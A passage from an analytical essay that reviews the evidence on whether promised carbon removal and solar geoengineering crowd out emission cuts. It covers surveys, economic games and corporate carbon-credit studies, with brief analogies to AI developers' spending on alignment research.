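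Grant chose the 20% for illustration. In *The Uncertain Policy Price of Scaling Direct Air Capture*, Chiani, Andreoni and colleagues (2026) modelled the growth of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. They sampled 3,000 combinations of costs, growth rates, financing and subsidies, and ran each under two levels of climate policy. The machines removed a billion tonnes a year by 2050 in only 4% of runs under current national pledges and 6% under net-zero policies, and never reached that scale unless subsidies peaked at $425 a tonne or more. All removal methods together now remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, 99.9% of it through forestry and other land use. The 4% and 6% figures depend on the ranges the researchers chose, and other methods may do better, but a 20% chance of failure looks like a mild assumption.

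### McLaren's three types of deterrence

McLaren estimated how much carbon might stay in the air if promised removal went badly wrong. He distinguished three ways this could happen and gave an estimate for each up to 2100, in billions of tonnes of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| Type | What goes wrong | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | Planned removal replaces cuts and never arrives | 50 | 229 |
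| Rebounds | Attempts at removal cause new emissions | 25 | 134 |
| Imagined offsets | People skip further cuts that no planned removal matches | 297 | 182 |
| All three | | 371 | 545 |

For substitution and failure, McLaren first estimated the share of carbon removal that replaces emission cuts, using two methods. One compared the amount of removal needed in scenarios with extremely ambitious emission cuts to the median amount in a 2018 report by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. The other used studies that had run the same model with and without removal. From these he took a central estimate of 70%. He counted the remaining 30% as an addition to emission cuts, such as removal that offsets emissions nobody knows how to eliminate.

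McLaren then applied the 70% to the amounts of removal in published scenarios for 1.5°C. The IPCC's range of 71 to 281 billion tonnes of carbon gives 50 to 197 billion. *An inter-model assessment of the role of direct air capture* (Realmonte, Drouet and colleagues, 2019) had a higher range of 164 to 327 billion, which gives 115 to 229 billion. McLaren's range of 50 to 229 billion runs from the lowest of these results to the highest, and it assumes that none of the removal is delivered. The high figure equals about 840 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than the entire budget in Grant's main runs.

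Rebounds include using captured carbon dioxide to force more oil out of old wells. For each extra barrel, about 82 kilograms of carbon are stored underground and 117 to 155 kilograms are released. Clearing land to grow fuel crops can also release carbon.

The estimate for imagined offsets has the weakest basis. McLaren took all the emission cuts expected to cost more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, because advocates often promise removal for less than that. He subtracted the emissions still allowed under the budget and the cuts that planned removal had already replaced, then treated the rest as at risk. Scenarios with more planned removal leave less at risk, which is why this row runs from high to low. The estimate makes up 80% of the low total and a third of the high one, yet no model or observation shows that anyone would abandon all those cuts. McLaren presents the result as a plausible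 worst case and says that all three types may be unlikely to reach their maximum together.

### Where "0.3 to 1.5°C" comes from

Markusson, von Rothkirch and Dooley wrote in *Beyond 'doing both'* (January 2026) that mitigation deterrence "could be causing" an overshoot of the 1.5°C limit by 0.3 to 1.5°C. They cite McLaren and Grant.

McLaren's own range for the added warming is 0.27 to 1.40°C. He multiplied his carbon totals by the IPCC's range for the warming caused by each trillion tonnes of carbon, 0.73 to 2.57°C. His highest total is only about one and a half times his lowest, while the highest warming rate is three and a half times the lowest, so most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how the climate responds to carbon, not about deterrence. Even the 0.27°C figure assumes that all three types of deterrence occur. At the median warming rate, substitution and failure alone would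 add roughly 0.1 to 0.4°C.

Grant's figure of 0.2 to 0.3°C is the excess over goals of 1.75°C and 2°C, not over a 1.5°C goal. It comes from a run in which the planner keeps expecting removal within ten years, and removal keeps failing to arrive until 2100. Neither paper estimates 1.5°C of extra warming. Both describe what would happen this century if removal failed for decades, so "could be causing" misstates a conditional warning as a claim about the present.

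### What the comparison proves

Only the expected remedy differs within each of Grant's pairs of runs, which is close to the comparison needed for AI. In the 1.75°C runs at a 5% discount rate, E₀ is a 70% cut by 2030 and E₁ is a 30% cut, so crowding out is 40 percentage points. If the real chance of failure is 10%, E* is also about 70%, and nearly all of the crowding out is excess.

But a model that minimises cost will use a cheaper option whenever it has one, so the runs were bound to show removal replacing some emission cuts. We can learn from them only how large the effect is and when it occurs. The runs represent the choices of a planner who trusts removal completely and faces no voters, lobbyists or rivals. Detlef van Vuuren, who works on a Dutch model called IMAGE, told Carbon Brief that the idea of such scenarios "is not to present forecasts". To find out whether governments behave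 this way, we have to look at their record. The scenarios may have influenced that record, since McLaren argues that policymakers tend to treat as truth what modellers regard as experiments.

The climate calculation also applies poorly to AI, where safety work has no fixed budget or common unit. Discounting hardly matters over two years, because at 5% a year a cost that far away still counts for 91% of its value. The logic of hedging applies more directly. If a developer could not recover from the failure of automated alignment research, even a small chance of failure would justify much more safety work now.

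### Is it efficient to rely on removal?

An economist could accept all these numbers and still think that postponing most of the displaced cuts is justified. In Grant's runs, removal lowered the average cost of meeting the 1.75°C goal from about 3% of GDP to 1%. Without it, costs peaked at 5–6% of GDP in the mid-2030s, a burden that might fall hardest on poorer households and regions. *Separating CO2 emission from removal targets comes with limited cost impacts* (2025) states the general principle that a single market, with one carbon price for cuts and removals, delivers the economically efficient amount of removal.

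The principle holds if a promised tonne of removal is as good as an avoided tonne of emissions, and most published scenarios assume this by leaving out delivery risk. Grant's result shows how much the efficient plan can change when that risk is included. The same 2025 paper also concedes that a single market might overuse removal because the price may not fully reflect removal's sustainability risks, and it finds that separate targets would add only limited costs. *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* (Ampah, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate mandates for emission cuts and near-term removal.

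Policymakers can plan for carbon removal to fall short and still invest in it. Bindl, Edwards and Cui (2025) studied what happens when planned and actual removal differ in *Risks of relying on uncertain carbon dioxide removal in climate policy*. According to Climate Action Lab's *Mattie and Morgan's research highlights the risks*, they advise investing early in new removal methods, keeping initial expectations of them low and pursuing ambitious emission cuts at the source.

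The two possible mistakes also leave a planner with different options. In Grant's model runs, a planner who cuts emissions quickly in the 2020s and then finds that removal works can ease the cuts, and fossil fuel use levels off for 40 years. Or the planner can keep cutting and use removal as well, which takes an additional 825 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air and leaves warming at about 1.2°C at the end of the century. This costs 20% more than meeting the 1.75°C goal without removal. A planner who cuts slowly and then finds that removal has failed can no longer meet the 1.75°C goal.

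## Experiments on whether hearing of a technical remedy lowers support for emission cuts

The planner in a climate model relies on carbon removal as soon as it is the cheaper option, but people who hear about a remedy may distrust it, be alarmed by it or soon forget it. Researchers have tested how people respond by randomly assigning some participants to read about a remedy and others not to. The group that reads nothing about the remedy represents E₀, and the other group represents E₁.

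The results for carbon removal and solar geoengineering should be considered separately because people react to the two differently. Planting trees sounds harmless to most people, but many are alarmed by the idea of spraying sulphur compounds into the upper atmosphere, which can make emission cuts look more urgent to them.

### Carbon removal

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from an online survey of 984 American adults by Campbell-Arvai, Wolske and colleagues (2017). Some participants read about carbon removal in general and others about a single method. Those who read about removal in general, about air-capture machines, or about power stations that burn plants and store the carbon came to see climate change as less of a threat. People who felt less threatened also supported emission-cutting policies less. This pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about reforestation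 did not produce the pattern, and it raised support for emission cuts among conservatives.

The survey found an indirect effect, which can exist without any fall in total support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text lowers perceived threat by 0.2 points and that each point of perceived threat is associated with half a point of support. The indirect effect is a fall of 0.1 points. If the same text also persuades some readers that the problem must be serious, and so raises support by 0.06 points, the net fall is only 0.04. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found partial offsets in some cases. The texts were assigned at random, but how threatened each person felt was not, so the link between threat and support is a correlation.

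The same four researchers later ran two more experiments and found almost no crowding out. Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether earlier studies had disagreed because they described the technologies differently. The first experiment put a message about carbon removal into a national survey. The second had four groups, which read about removal, climate damage such as floods and heat waves, both, or neither. A summary from the University of Michigan's Ford School, *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022), reports that crowding out was very small or absent, depending on the design. Information about removal had little effect on support for emission cuts even when people also read about the damage. Because this team had previously found crowding out, its result is better evidence against a large effect than a null result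 from sceptics would be.

*The role of framing in public support for direct air capture* (Sloot and Bostrom, 2024) reports an experiment that varied how necessary carbon removal was made to seem. Some of the 2,891 American participants read that air-capture machines were essential, and others read that the need for them depended on future emission cuts. The descriptions also varied in whether the machines would remove past or future emissions. One question asked how participants would divide money between air capture and measures such as renewable energy, which is close to the choice a budget-holder faces. The wording had only weak effects on support for air capture. But because all the participants read about the machines, the experiment cannot show whether hearing of them at all draws money away from emission cuts.

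### Solar geoengineering

In the experiment that critics of the crowding-out hypothesis cite most often, people who read about solar geoengineering bought more carbon offsets than people who did not. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave 658 Germans €10 each, which they could keep or spend on offsets. Each offset cost €1 and paid for a 50-kilogram cut in carbon dioxide emissions. Participants who read the shorter of two texts about climate change bought 4.00 offsets on average, those who read the longer one bought 4.22, and those who read about aerosol injection, a form of solar geoengineering that sprays reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, bought 4.59.

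The evidence that purchases rose is weaker than the evidence that they did not fall. Chance could explain the raw gap of about 0.6 offsets. The gap grows to 0.77 and becomes statistically significant only after adjusting for people's answers to other questions, including whether they felt morally obliged to help. Participants answered those questions after reading the texts, so the adjustment could distort the comparison if the texts changed their answers. The researchers also excluded 604 of the 1,262 people who finished, many of them for going too fast to have read anything. Still, the raw averages are consistent with a fall of little more than 0.1 offsets at most, and even people who thought aerosol injection would work did not buy fewer. Of those who read about it, 42% said they were now more alarmed about climate change and 3% said they were less alarmed.

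In a survey experiment by Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, hearing about solar geoengineering also raised Americans' support for a national carbon tax. The rise came from people with egalitarian and communitarian outlooks. However, eight experiments with 2,514 people in total found no strong or reliable effect in either direction.

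A larger experiment in April 2024 suggests why the effects on policy support are so small. Researchers surveyed 2,509 Americans and registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. Participants read about emission cuts, about aerosol injection and its risks, about both or about neither, and then rated eight climate policies. None of the texts changed average support significantly. People who read both scored 0.05 standard deviations higher than people who read neither, where a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. But the balanced text on aerosol injection made people trust the remedy less. It lowered their confidence that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts by 0.14 standard deviations, and raised their expectation that delay would force the world to use unproven and harmful technologies by 0.20.

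In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) had 2,284 American participants each read three short texts. Two of them, on abortion and gene editing, were included to hide the experiment's purpose. The third was about solar geoengineering, ordinary emission cuts or racism. Participants could then give up to 30 pence they had earned to a charity, and could click through to petitions.

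| Text | Gave to the climate charity | Clicked on the climate petition | Support for a carbon tax (1–5) | Intention to cut own emissions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | 15.4% | 15.3% | 3.71 | 3.25 |
| Ordinary emission cuts | 14.3% | 16.2% | 3.81 | 3.45 |
| Racism | 14.8% | 15.8% | 3.80 | 3.29 |

None of the differences between the first row and the last is significant. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also calculated how large an effect their experiment could have missed, which few other teams did. They could rule out a change of five percentage points or more in the share of people who gave to the climate charity. But only about 15% gave, so hearing of the remedy could have deterred nearly a third of donors and the change would still have been under five points. The experiment is therefore much better evidence against a large fall in support than against a modest one.

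The widest gap in the last column is between the text on solar geoengineering and the text on ordinary emission cuts. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the gap is nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although this is one of many possible comparisons. People who read about solar geoengineering were about as willing to cut their own emissions as people who read about racism, while the text on ordinary emission cuts seems to have raised willingness. If so, hearing about a remedy could do harm by taking up attention that emission cuts would otherwise have had, even if it puts nobody off. This is only a possibility, because the April 2024 experiment compared the same two kinds of text and found no such gap in support for policies.

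A glowing description of a technical remedy can lower support for emission cuts. Raimi and colleagues (2019) gave Americans different descriptions of solar geoengineering, and support for emission cuts fell among those who read that people would hardly have to do anything else. Later researchers disagree about whether the study's milder descriptions also lowered support. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo write that support fell whatever the framing, though the size and significance of the fall varied. The researchers who ran the April 2024 experiment report that a more moderate description had no such effect. Both could be right if support fell only slightly among people who read the milder descriptions, by amounts that chance might explain.

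### Page likes and newsletter sign-ups

The Facebook experiments by Merk and Wagner covered both remedies and found little or no effect overall, although there was one clear fall. In the first experiment, advertisements for an American environmental group asked whether clean technology or solar geoengineering could help with climate change, and invited people to promote "sensible" or "rational" policy. The two technologies attracted about the same share of likes. In another experiment, about 91,000 users interested in the environment saw an advertisement for the group's newsletter. Some versions presented a remedy as a distraction from emission cuts, and others as a way to limit climate change without them. The table shows the share of users who signed up.

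| Advertisement | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts only | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Carbon removal as a distraction from cuts | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Carbon removal in place of cuts | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| Solar geoengineering as a distraction from cuts | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% |
| Solar geoengineering in place of cuts | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% |

Any mention of either remedy lowered sign-ups among liberals, by between 36% and 57%. Sign-ups also fell among moderates, while the falls among conservatives could be due to chance. Merk and Wagner say the remedies crowded out engagement with climate action, but the figures fit other explanations at least as well. The "in place of cuts" advertisements asked people to support work on the remedy. If people had been turning from emission cuts to the remedy, those advertisements should have done better than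 the usual message, but they did worse. The "distraction" advertisements did ask for help with emission cuts, but they were nearly twice as long as the usual message and half their words were about an unfamiliar technology, so many users may have scrolled past them. When the same messages asked a separate group of users for a like instead of an email address, the "distraction" versions did about as well as the usual message among liberals.

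### Games with a second chance

Unlike people answering a survey, governments and AI developers have to think about what others will do. Economists study how people decide in that situation using games in which players lose real money if their group fails to prevent a simulated disaster.

Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, recruited 120 students to play in groups of three. In each of 15 rounds, each player had 100 units of money and could invest any part of it in protecting the group. From the sixth round on, some players could also use free geoengineering to make up part of the shortfall after seeing how much their group had invested. The highest level any player chose applied to the whole group, and too much geoengineering did damage.

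Players with and without the geoengineering option both invested about 48 units a round at first. Over the last ten rounds, those without it averaged 32.6 units and those with it averaged 41.0, about a quarter more. The option slowed the decline that usually sets in when people play such games repeatedly, but it did not raise investment above its starting level. Players probably invested more to protect themselves from one another's geoengineering. Groups used about 25% more of it than was best for them, mostly because of the player who preferred the highest level, and larger investments beforehand left less for that player to do.

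How players respond also depends on whether they expect the remedy to work. In a second game, reported in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023), 104 people played in groups of four, with 200 tokens per group. A group that contributed 100 tokens was safe. If it fell short, any one player could deploy geoengineering for the whole group. The players kept all their remaining tokens if it worked and lost them if it failed. They knew the odds of success before they contributed.

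| Chance that geoengineering works | Average contribution per group | Groups that reached 100 tokens | Players who chose to deploy it if their group fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not available | 77.9 | 8% | |
| 10% | 95.0 | 39% | 7% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33% | 3% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36% | 15% |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8% | 80% |

Contributions rose by about a fifth when the remedy was doubtful and fell by 16% when it was reliable, though the experiment was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the fall.

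The fall in contributions at 90% comes closer to a justified postponement than any other result in these experiments. A group that pays for full protection keeps 100 of its 200 tokens, while a group that contributes nothing and deploys a remedy with a 90% chance of success keeps 180 on average. Unless the players were extremely cautious, their best contribution was therefore zero, but they still gave 65 tokens. In the terms used for Northgate, E₀ was 78, E₁ was 65 and E* was close to zero, so the players postponed far less than the odds justified. At 10%, a group that contributed nothing and deployed the remedy would have kept 20 tokens on average, and almost nobody relied on it.

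### Expecting other people to slacken

In a third game, most of the problems came from players who worried that geoengineering would crowd out contributions. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) describes the game, which had four citizens and one policymaker. Each citizen had 100 tokens, worth a cent apiece. If the citizens contributed fewer than 160 tokens in total, everyone would lose everything in a disaster unless geoengineering prevented it. The policymaker could not contribute but could use geoengineering at no cost. It had a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of preventing the disaster completely and did no harm if it failed. The policymaker knew the exact chance, while the citizens knew only the five possibilities and whether the policymaker had used geoengineering.

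In this design, justified crowding out is zero, so any fall in citizens' contributions would be excess. A citizen who treats the five possibilities as equally likely will put the chance of success at 50%. If the others each give 40 tokens, this citizen can also give 40 and keep 60 for certain. Giving nothing would leave the citizen with 100 tokens half the time, or 50 on average.

Citizens gave the same amount whether or not the policymaker had used geoengineering. *Climate Games* (2024), a book on such experiments by the same researchers, describes a second version in which half the citizens did not know the possible odds and could imagine any odds they liked. Other groups played without hearing of geoengineering. Citizens gave around 50 tokens in every version, and only slightly less when they had heard of geoengineering.

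Most policymakers nevertheless held geoengineering back when it was unlikely to work. When the chance of success was 90%, 99% of them used it, but only 39% did when the chance was 10%. They may have feared that citizens would contribute less if it was used, which would matter more with a weak remedy because policymakers would still need those contributions. But they may also have thought a 10% chance was not worth bothering with.

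Most policymakers withheld geoengineering when its odds of working were lowest, and almost none did when they were highest. The paper's summary puts this more strongly, saying that policymakers "do not use geoengineering" although everyone would be better off if they did. Baiman (2022), in a mailing-list post about the paper, quotes its finding from simulations that withholding the remedy made groups less likely to avert the disaster. The loss cannot have been large at the lowest odds, where the remedy worked 10% of the time and 61% of policymakers withheld it. Even if the citizens had never reached 160 tokens, using it every time would have saved only about 6 more groups in 100.

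Baiman also objects that the game covers only a remedy that either works completely or fails, and that cannot backfire, which leaves out carbon removal and smaller, local forms of cooling. In the same exchange, Wil Burns, a visiting professor at Northwestern University, made the more damaging objection that real policymakers who favoured geoengineering might not describe it to the public as neutrally as the experimenters did. If they oversold it, citizens might well support emission cuts less, as readers of the most optimistic text in Raimi's experiment did.

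Fear of this effect is common outside the laboratory. In Sloot and Bostrom's survey, the people most worried about climate change were more likely both to support air-capture machines and to expect them to prolong the use of fossil fuels. A government with a similar fear about AI might refuse to fund automated alignment research in case developers responded by cutting their own safety teams. If developers would not have made those cuts, the refusal would lose useful research without protecting any existing safety work.

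### From survey panels to research directors

Nobody seems to have pooled the climate experiments in a meta-analysis, and no experiment appears to have tested whether optimism about AI lowers support for AI safety measures. Drawing lessons for AI therefore requires judging which of the climate results are specific to climate change.

Of these findings, the effect of exaggeration probably applies best to AI alignment. Balanced information about a remedy rarely lowered support for emission cuts, but a promise that little else would be necessary sometimes did. A director at Northgate who learns that AI agents do well on clearly scored tasks, and also that much of alignment research has no clear score, is roughly like the people who read the balanced text in April 2024. A director who hears only about the agents' success is closer to Raimi's most optimistic group. Anthropic did include the caveat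 about scoring with its own results, but it is unclear how much attention such a warning would get in a budget meeting.

The increases in effort are probably the findings that apply least well to AI alignment. Some of them seem to come from alarm at spraying particles into the sky. Members of the public might be just as alarmed to learn that AI will align its own successors. A research director who works with AI agents every day is more likely to see them as useful colleagues, and so may respond more as people did to reforestation or air capture. In the games, players contributed more partly to stop a reckless member of the group from using the remedy. That worked because a group that contributed enough no longer needed the remedy. If Northgate hires more interpretability researchers, that won't prevent a rival from handing alignment over to an untested AI unless the rival adopts what they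 find.

Directors also stand to gain much more from cutting back. Participants in these experiments had a few cents, a few euros or about $20 at stake, and most of them read a single short text about a technology they had barely heard of. A director can move millions of dollars from safety to products, with a competitor close behind, after hearing for years from trusted colleagues that automation is coming. The experiments would also miss effects that would matter at a developer. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could not have detected a fall of a tenth in the number of donors, but cutting a safety budget by a tenth would be a serious decision. On the other hand, directors know far more about the remedy than a survey panel does, and part of their job is to ask whether it will work.

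The closest evidence on specialists comes from a survey rather than an experiment. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2018), in *Do climate engineering experts display moral-hazard behaviour?*, asked 253 climate researchers to imagine being in charge of global climate strategy until 2030 and to divide the budget. Experts on carbon removal and solar geoengineering did not give emission cuts a smaller share than other climate researchers did. So familiarity with a remedy does not inevitably lead people to rely on it. But the researchers had chosen their own fields, the budget was imaginary, and about half of the researchers worked in Germany, where the main research programme assessed these technologies rather than developing them. The result may not apply to staff at an AI developer, who are building the remedy themselves for an employer that hopes to sell it.

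A similar test for AI would be cheap. Researchers could ask managers at AI developers and grantmaking foundations to divide a safety budget between interpretability, oversight, automated alignment research and a reserve for later years. They would first randomly assign each manager to read a balanced account of what automated research has achieved, an enthusiastic account, or nothing about it. The budget would still be hypothetical, but the answers would come from people who make such decisions, and would show whether optimism about automation reduces total current spending on safety or only moves money from one kind of safety work to another.

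## What companies and governments did when they could count on offsets or removal

The people in these experiments had little at stake, but large companies have spent real money on carbon credits, which are close to a remedy for emissions. Companies have been able to buy them since the early 2000s. Each credit represents one tonne of greenhouse gas that someone else has kept out of the air or removed from it. A company that "retires" a credit, so that nobody can use it again, can claim to have cancelled out a tonne of its own emissions. If credits crowd out emission cuts, companies that can buy them will cut their own emissions less than they otherwise would.

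### Credits at 89 large companies

In *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies*, Stolz and Probst (2025) found no significant difference between companies that retired more carbon credits and those that retired fewer, either in how fast they had cut their direct emissions over about five years or in how strong their targets were for the period to 2050. The comparison allowed for revenue, industry and home continent. It covered 39 oil and gas companies, 27 airlines and 23 carmakers, which together retired about a quarter of the credits on the voluntary market in 2022. The data came from more than 400 annual and sustainability reports and from CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from companies.

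The test could have missed a modest effect, since the comparison of past emissions covers only 78 companies. Stolz and Probst also left out Inpex, an oil and gas company whose direct emissions had risen by 1,085%. Including it would have changed the result substantially. Leaving it out is reasonable for learning about typical companies, but Inpex is also one of three companies in the sample that count credits towards their emission targets, and those companies are the first place to look for crowding out.

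Most of the companies spent very little on credits. Even for the five that used the most, spending on credits averaged about 1% of capital investment. Total emissions in the table include those of a company's suppliers and customers.

| Company | Share of total emissions offset | Spending on credits relative to capital investment |
|---|---|---|
| easyJet | 78.2% | 2.7% |
| Delta Air Lines | 43.7% | 1.8% |
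| Eni | 1.4% | 0.14–0.38% |
| Volkswagen Group | 1.1% | 0.13–0.20% |

Stolz and Probst describe two ways credits could still displace emission cuts, and find signs of both. The first is competition for a fixed budget. In 2020 Delta promised to spend $1 billion over ten years on becoming climate neutral, a budget that covered both credits and its own emission cuts. Within three years it had spent $284 million on credits. If the budget was $100 million a year, that left $16 million for everything else over those three years. When easyJet stopped offsetting on a large scale in 2022, it said it would put the money into decarbonising its own operations.

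These are the study's clearest cases of crowding out, but even they are open to question. Delta said in 2023 that it would need more money to meet its targets, so the budget may not have been as fixed as it looked. No one knows whether Delta would have promised $1 billion if it couldn't have bought credits and immediately called itself carbon neutral.

The second way is through emission targets, which Shell, Eni and Inpex all allow themselves to meet partly with credits, so a credit can directly replace a cut. Eni has published how many credits it plans to use, while Shell and Inpex have not.

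European companies also had a reason to cut emissions whether or not they bought voluntary credits. They must buy allowances for much of what they emit, and credits generally don't reduce that bill. The five European companies that retired the most credits spent, on average, only 5.7% as much on them as on compulsory allowances. The allowance requirement may partly explain why credits did not visibly crowd out emissions cuts.

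### When a rating agency changed its method

Companies that buy credits differ from companies that don't, so any simple comparison of the two is doubtful. *Carbon Offsets* (Kim, Li and Wu, 2026) avoids part of this problem by using an event that no company chose. At the end of 2018, Sustainalytics, an agency that rates companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, changed its method. Companies moved up or down their industry's ranking by about 20 percentiles on average, though the companies themselves had not changed. Those that moved down lost institutional investors and had a new reason to look greener.

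After a downgrade, the average company offset an additional 24–25% of its direct emissions compared with companies that were not downgraded. Companies for which cutting emissions was expensive offset an additional 41–57% and made no significant cuts of their own, while those with cheaper options cut their own emissions and bought no more credits than before. Many of the heavy credit users were banks and service companies that emit little, so these large percentages represent few tonnes.

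The first group's response doesn't establish crowding out, because the new ratings changed the pressure on companies, not their access to credits. Finding E₀ would require observing the same bank under the same pressure in a world without credits. It might have cut its emissions, or it might have accepted the worse rating and done nothing. Kim and colleagues also report that companies that used more credits tended to have higher emissions the following year, and that the downgraded companies that increased their use of credits most were less likely to cut emissions. But companies that buy credits because their own cuts are too expensive would show the same pattern even if credits displaced nothing.

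If credits did displace cuts, some of that displacement could be justified. Cutting a tonne internally cost the companies in the data $159 on average, while the average credit cost $4.20. Paying someone else to make a genuine cut at that price would be good value for both the climate and the company. But many of the cuts may not have been genuine. About 97% of the projects behind these credits either had no rating from BeZero Carbon, a company that assesses them, or were rated below "moderate".

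Low-quality credits still helped companies recover from a downgrade. Downgraded companies without a board committee on ESG bought more credits but no better ones, which Kim and colleagues estimate cost roughly $43,000 per company. Downgraded companies that used unrated credits recovered their rankings and their investors about as well as those that cut emissions, while companies that did neither saw no recovery. Sustainalytics did not check the quality of credits beyond what companies disclosed, so it rewarded doubtful claims about as much as actual emissions cuts.

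The gap in price also weakens one of Stolz and Probst's arguments. They reason that credits are unlikely to crowd out much because companies spend so little on them. This holds for a fixed budget, where a dollar spent on credits displaces a dollar of investment, but not for an emissions target, where a $4 credit may replace a $159 cut. Shell's spending on credits was at most 0.25% of its capital investment. If each credit had replaced a cut that cost forty times as much, those cuts would have cost up to 10% of its capital investment. There is no evidence that this happened, but Shell's low spending on credits doesn't rule it out. The absence of a link between credits and emissions is better evidence against crowding out, though it comes from a small sample.

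### Why buyers of credits can look greener

Companies that sell services to the carbon market have claimed that firms buying credits cut their own emissions faster, the opposite of crowding out. Sylvera's *Carbon Credits* compared 51 large companies that bought credits with 51 that did not, from 2013 to 2021. The buyers cut their emissions by 6.2% a year and the others by 3.4%. Sylvera, which rates credits, concluded that investing in them indicates a genuine commitment to cutting emissions.

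Companies that buy credits could cut emissions faster than companies that don't, even if credits reduce cuts. Suppose half of all companies care about the climate and would cut their emissions by 8% a year without credits, but cut them by only 6.2% when they can buy credits. The other half never buy credits and cut by 3.4% a year either way. The buyers cut almost twice as fast as the others, even though credits lowered their cuts by 1.8 percentage points a year. Comparing believers and sceptics about automated alignment has the same problem, because the two groups may already differ in how much they care about safety.

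Sylvera's numbers have other problems. *Climate leadership means reducing real emissions*, a critique by SOMO, which campaigns against offsetting, points out that Sylvera neither listed the companies it studied nor explained how it chose them. The pandemic also distorted the data, and the gap between buyers and non-buyers narrows without airlines. Delta shows how much the choice of years matters. It bought credits for 27 million tonnes in 2021, when few people were flying, but by 2023 its direct emissions were almost back to their 2019 level.

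*Correlation or Causation?* (Lauer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a study by the consulting arm of the German Öko-Institut, adds that some of the reported cuts may not be real reductions in emissions. Companies can lower one measure of their emissions by buying certificates for renewable electricity, and Sylvera used that measure where it lacked a better one. Companies that buy these certificates are probably also more likely to buy carbon credits.

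Lauer and colleagues find that no existing study establishes whether using credits leads companies to cut their own emissions more, less or by the same amount. Carbon Market Watch, which has criticised Sylvera's report, commissioned and paid for the study, but this conclusion favours neither side. A larger comparison by MSCI, covering 2,665 companies, also found that credit users cut emissions faster, by 3.6% a year against 1.5% for non-users, but it has the same weakness as Sylvera's.

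They also explain how credits could increase emissions cuts. Some companies might refuse to set any climate target unless they could use credits to meet it. Once such a company has a target, each tonne it emits costs it the price of a credit, so it saves money by making any cut that costs less. With credits at about $4 a tonne, few cuts would cost less. Credits could also lead a company to set a more ambitious target than it otherwise would, but the effect on its own emissions is unclear.

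### Removal in national plans

Credits on sale today are an imperfect guide to the effect of carbon removal promised for 2050. Most of the projects behind them avoid emissions, for instance by generating renewable power, rather than removing carbon from the air. More importantly, a credit costs money now, and a buyer can at least try to check it. A government that counts on removal in 2050 pays nothing for it today, so no budget limits how much it can assume, and nobody can check the result for decades. The company studies may therefore understate the effect of promised removal.

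By early 2024, net-zero pledges covered nearly 90% of national emissions. Bloomberg's *The scientists who popularized carbon capture have a warning about it* (2025) reports that Climate Action Tracker, a group of climate researchers, found that most countries with a net-zero goal in their official plans rely on carbon removal to reach it. Countries have not said how they will achieve about 20% of the emission cuts they have pledged, and the group says the assumption is that carbon capture will supply much of this. Around 60 countries had updated their plans since agreeing in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels, but none had set a target for reducing oil and gas production.

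In 2001, Kenneth Möllersten and Michael Obersteiner proposed burning plants for energy and storing the carbon as a backup in case renewable power and other measures did not grow fast enough. Climate modellers later included the method in their scenarios. Laurie Laybourn, who runs a think tank on climate risk, told Bloomberg that people then used the scenarios without knowing the assumptions behind them, which gave politicians cover to say that ambitious temperature goals were still possible. Obersteiner says he and Möllersten stressed that future removal "should never be used as an excuse to delay emission reductions".

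But a government or company can rely on removal without cutting emissions less because of it. Some emissions are practically impossible to eliminate, so a net-zero plan needs some removal. Without that option, a government might have chosen a weaker goal instead of making deeper cuts. And countries that profit from oil and gas already had many reasons to avoid production targets before anyone proposed removing carbon from the air.

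### What each side counts as evidence

Experiments on the public mostly find little crowding out, and the study of 89 companies found no general pattern of it. But researchers who examine industries and policymaking find signs of delay in many places. Carton and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to what each group looks for. Those who study individuals define the problem narrowly, as a change in people's attitudes or choices after they learn about removal. Carton and colleagues object that this definition leaves out the political and economic setting in which governments and companies take up removal, and they argue for counting a broader range of evidence.

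For researchers on the structural side, evidence includes policy documents, interviews, lobbying, and rules that let removal stand in for cuts. Markusson, Buck and colleagues, in *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, introduce a collection of such studies:

- In Denmark, a large part of climate policy rests on biochar, a form of charcoal that stores carbon in soil. This allows intensive livestock farming to continue, although nobody knows whether biochar can be produced on the necessary scale.
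- European Union rules allow carbon stored in forests and soils to count against emissions from transport and other sectors.
- Petrochemical companies describe carbon captured from the air as a future raw material for plastics, which relieves them of having to plan for using less oil.
- In Switzerland, officials and others acknowledge the risk of delay but tend to answer it with the phrase "we need all the options" instead of discussing it.

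Nobody in these cases has to intend delay. Farmers, scientists and ministers may each support biochar for good reasons, but their combined support reduces the pressure on livestock farming. An experiment that measures individual attitudes would miss this, because the people involved may be no less concerned about the climate than before. *Carbon credit markets integrity challenges and emergent responses*, by 10 New Insights in Climate Science, similarly cites an analysis of large oil companies' net-zero strategies in which credits help to legitimise continued fossil fuel production.

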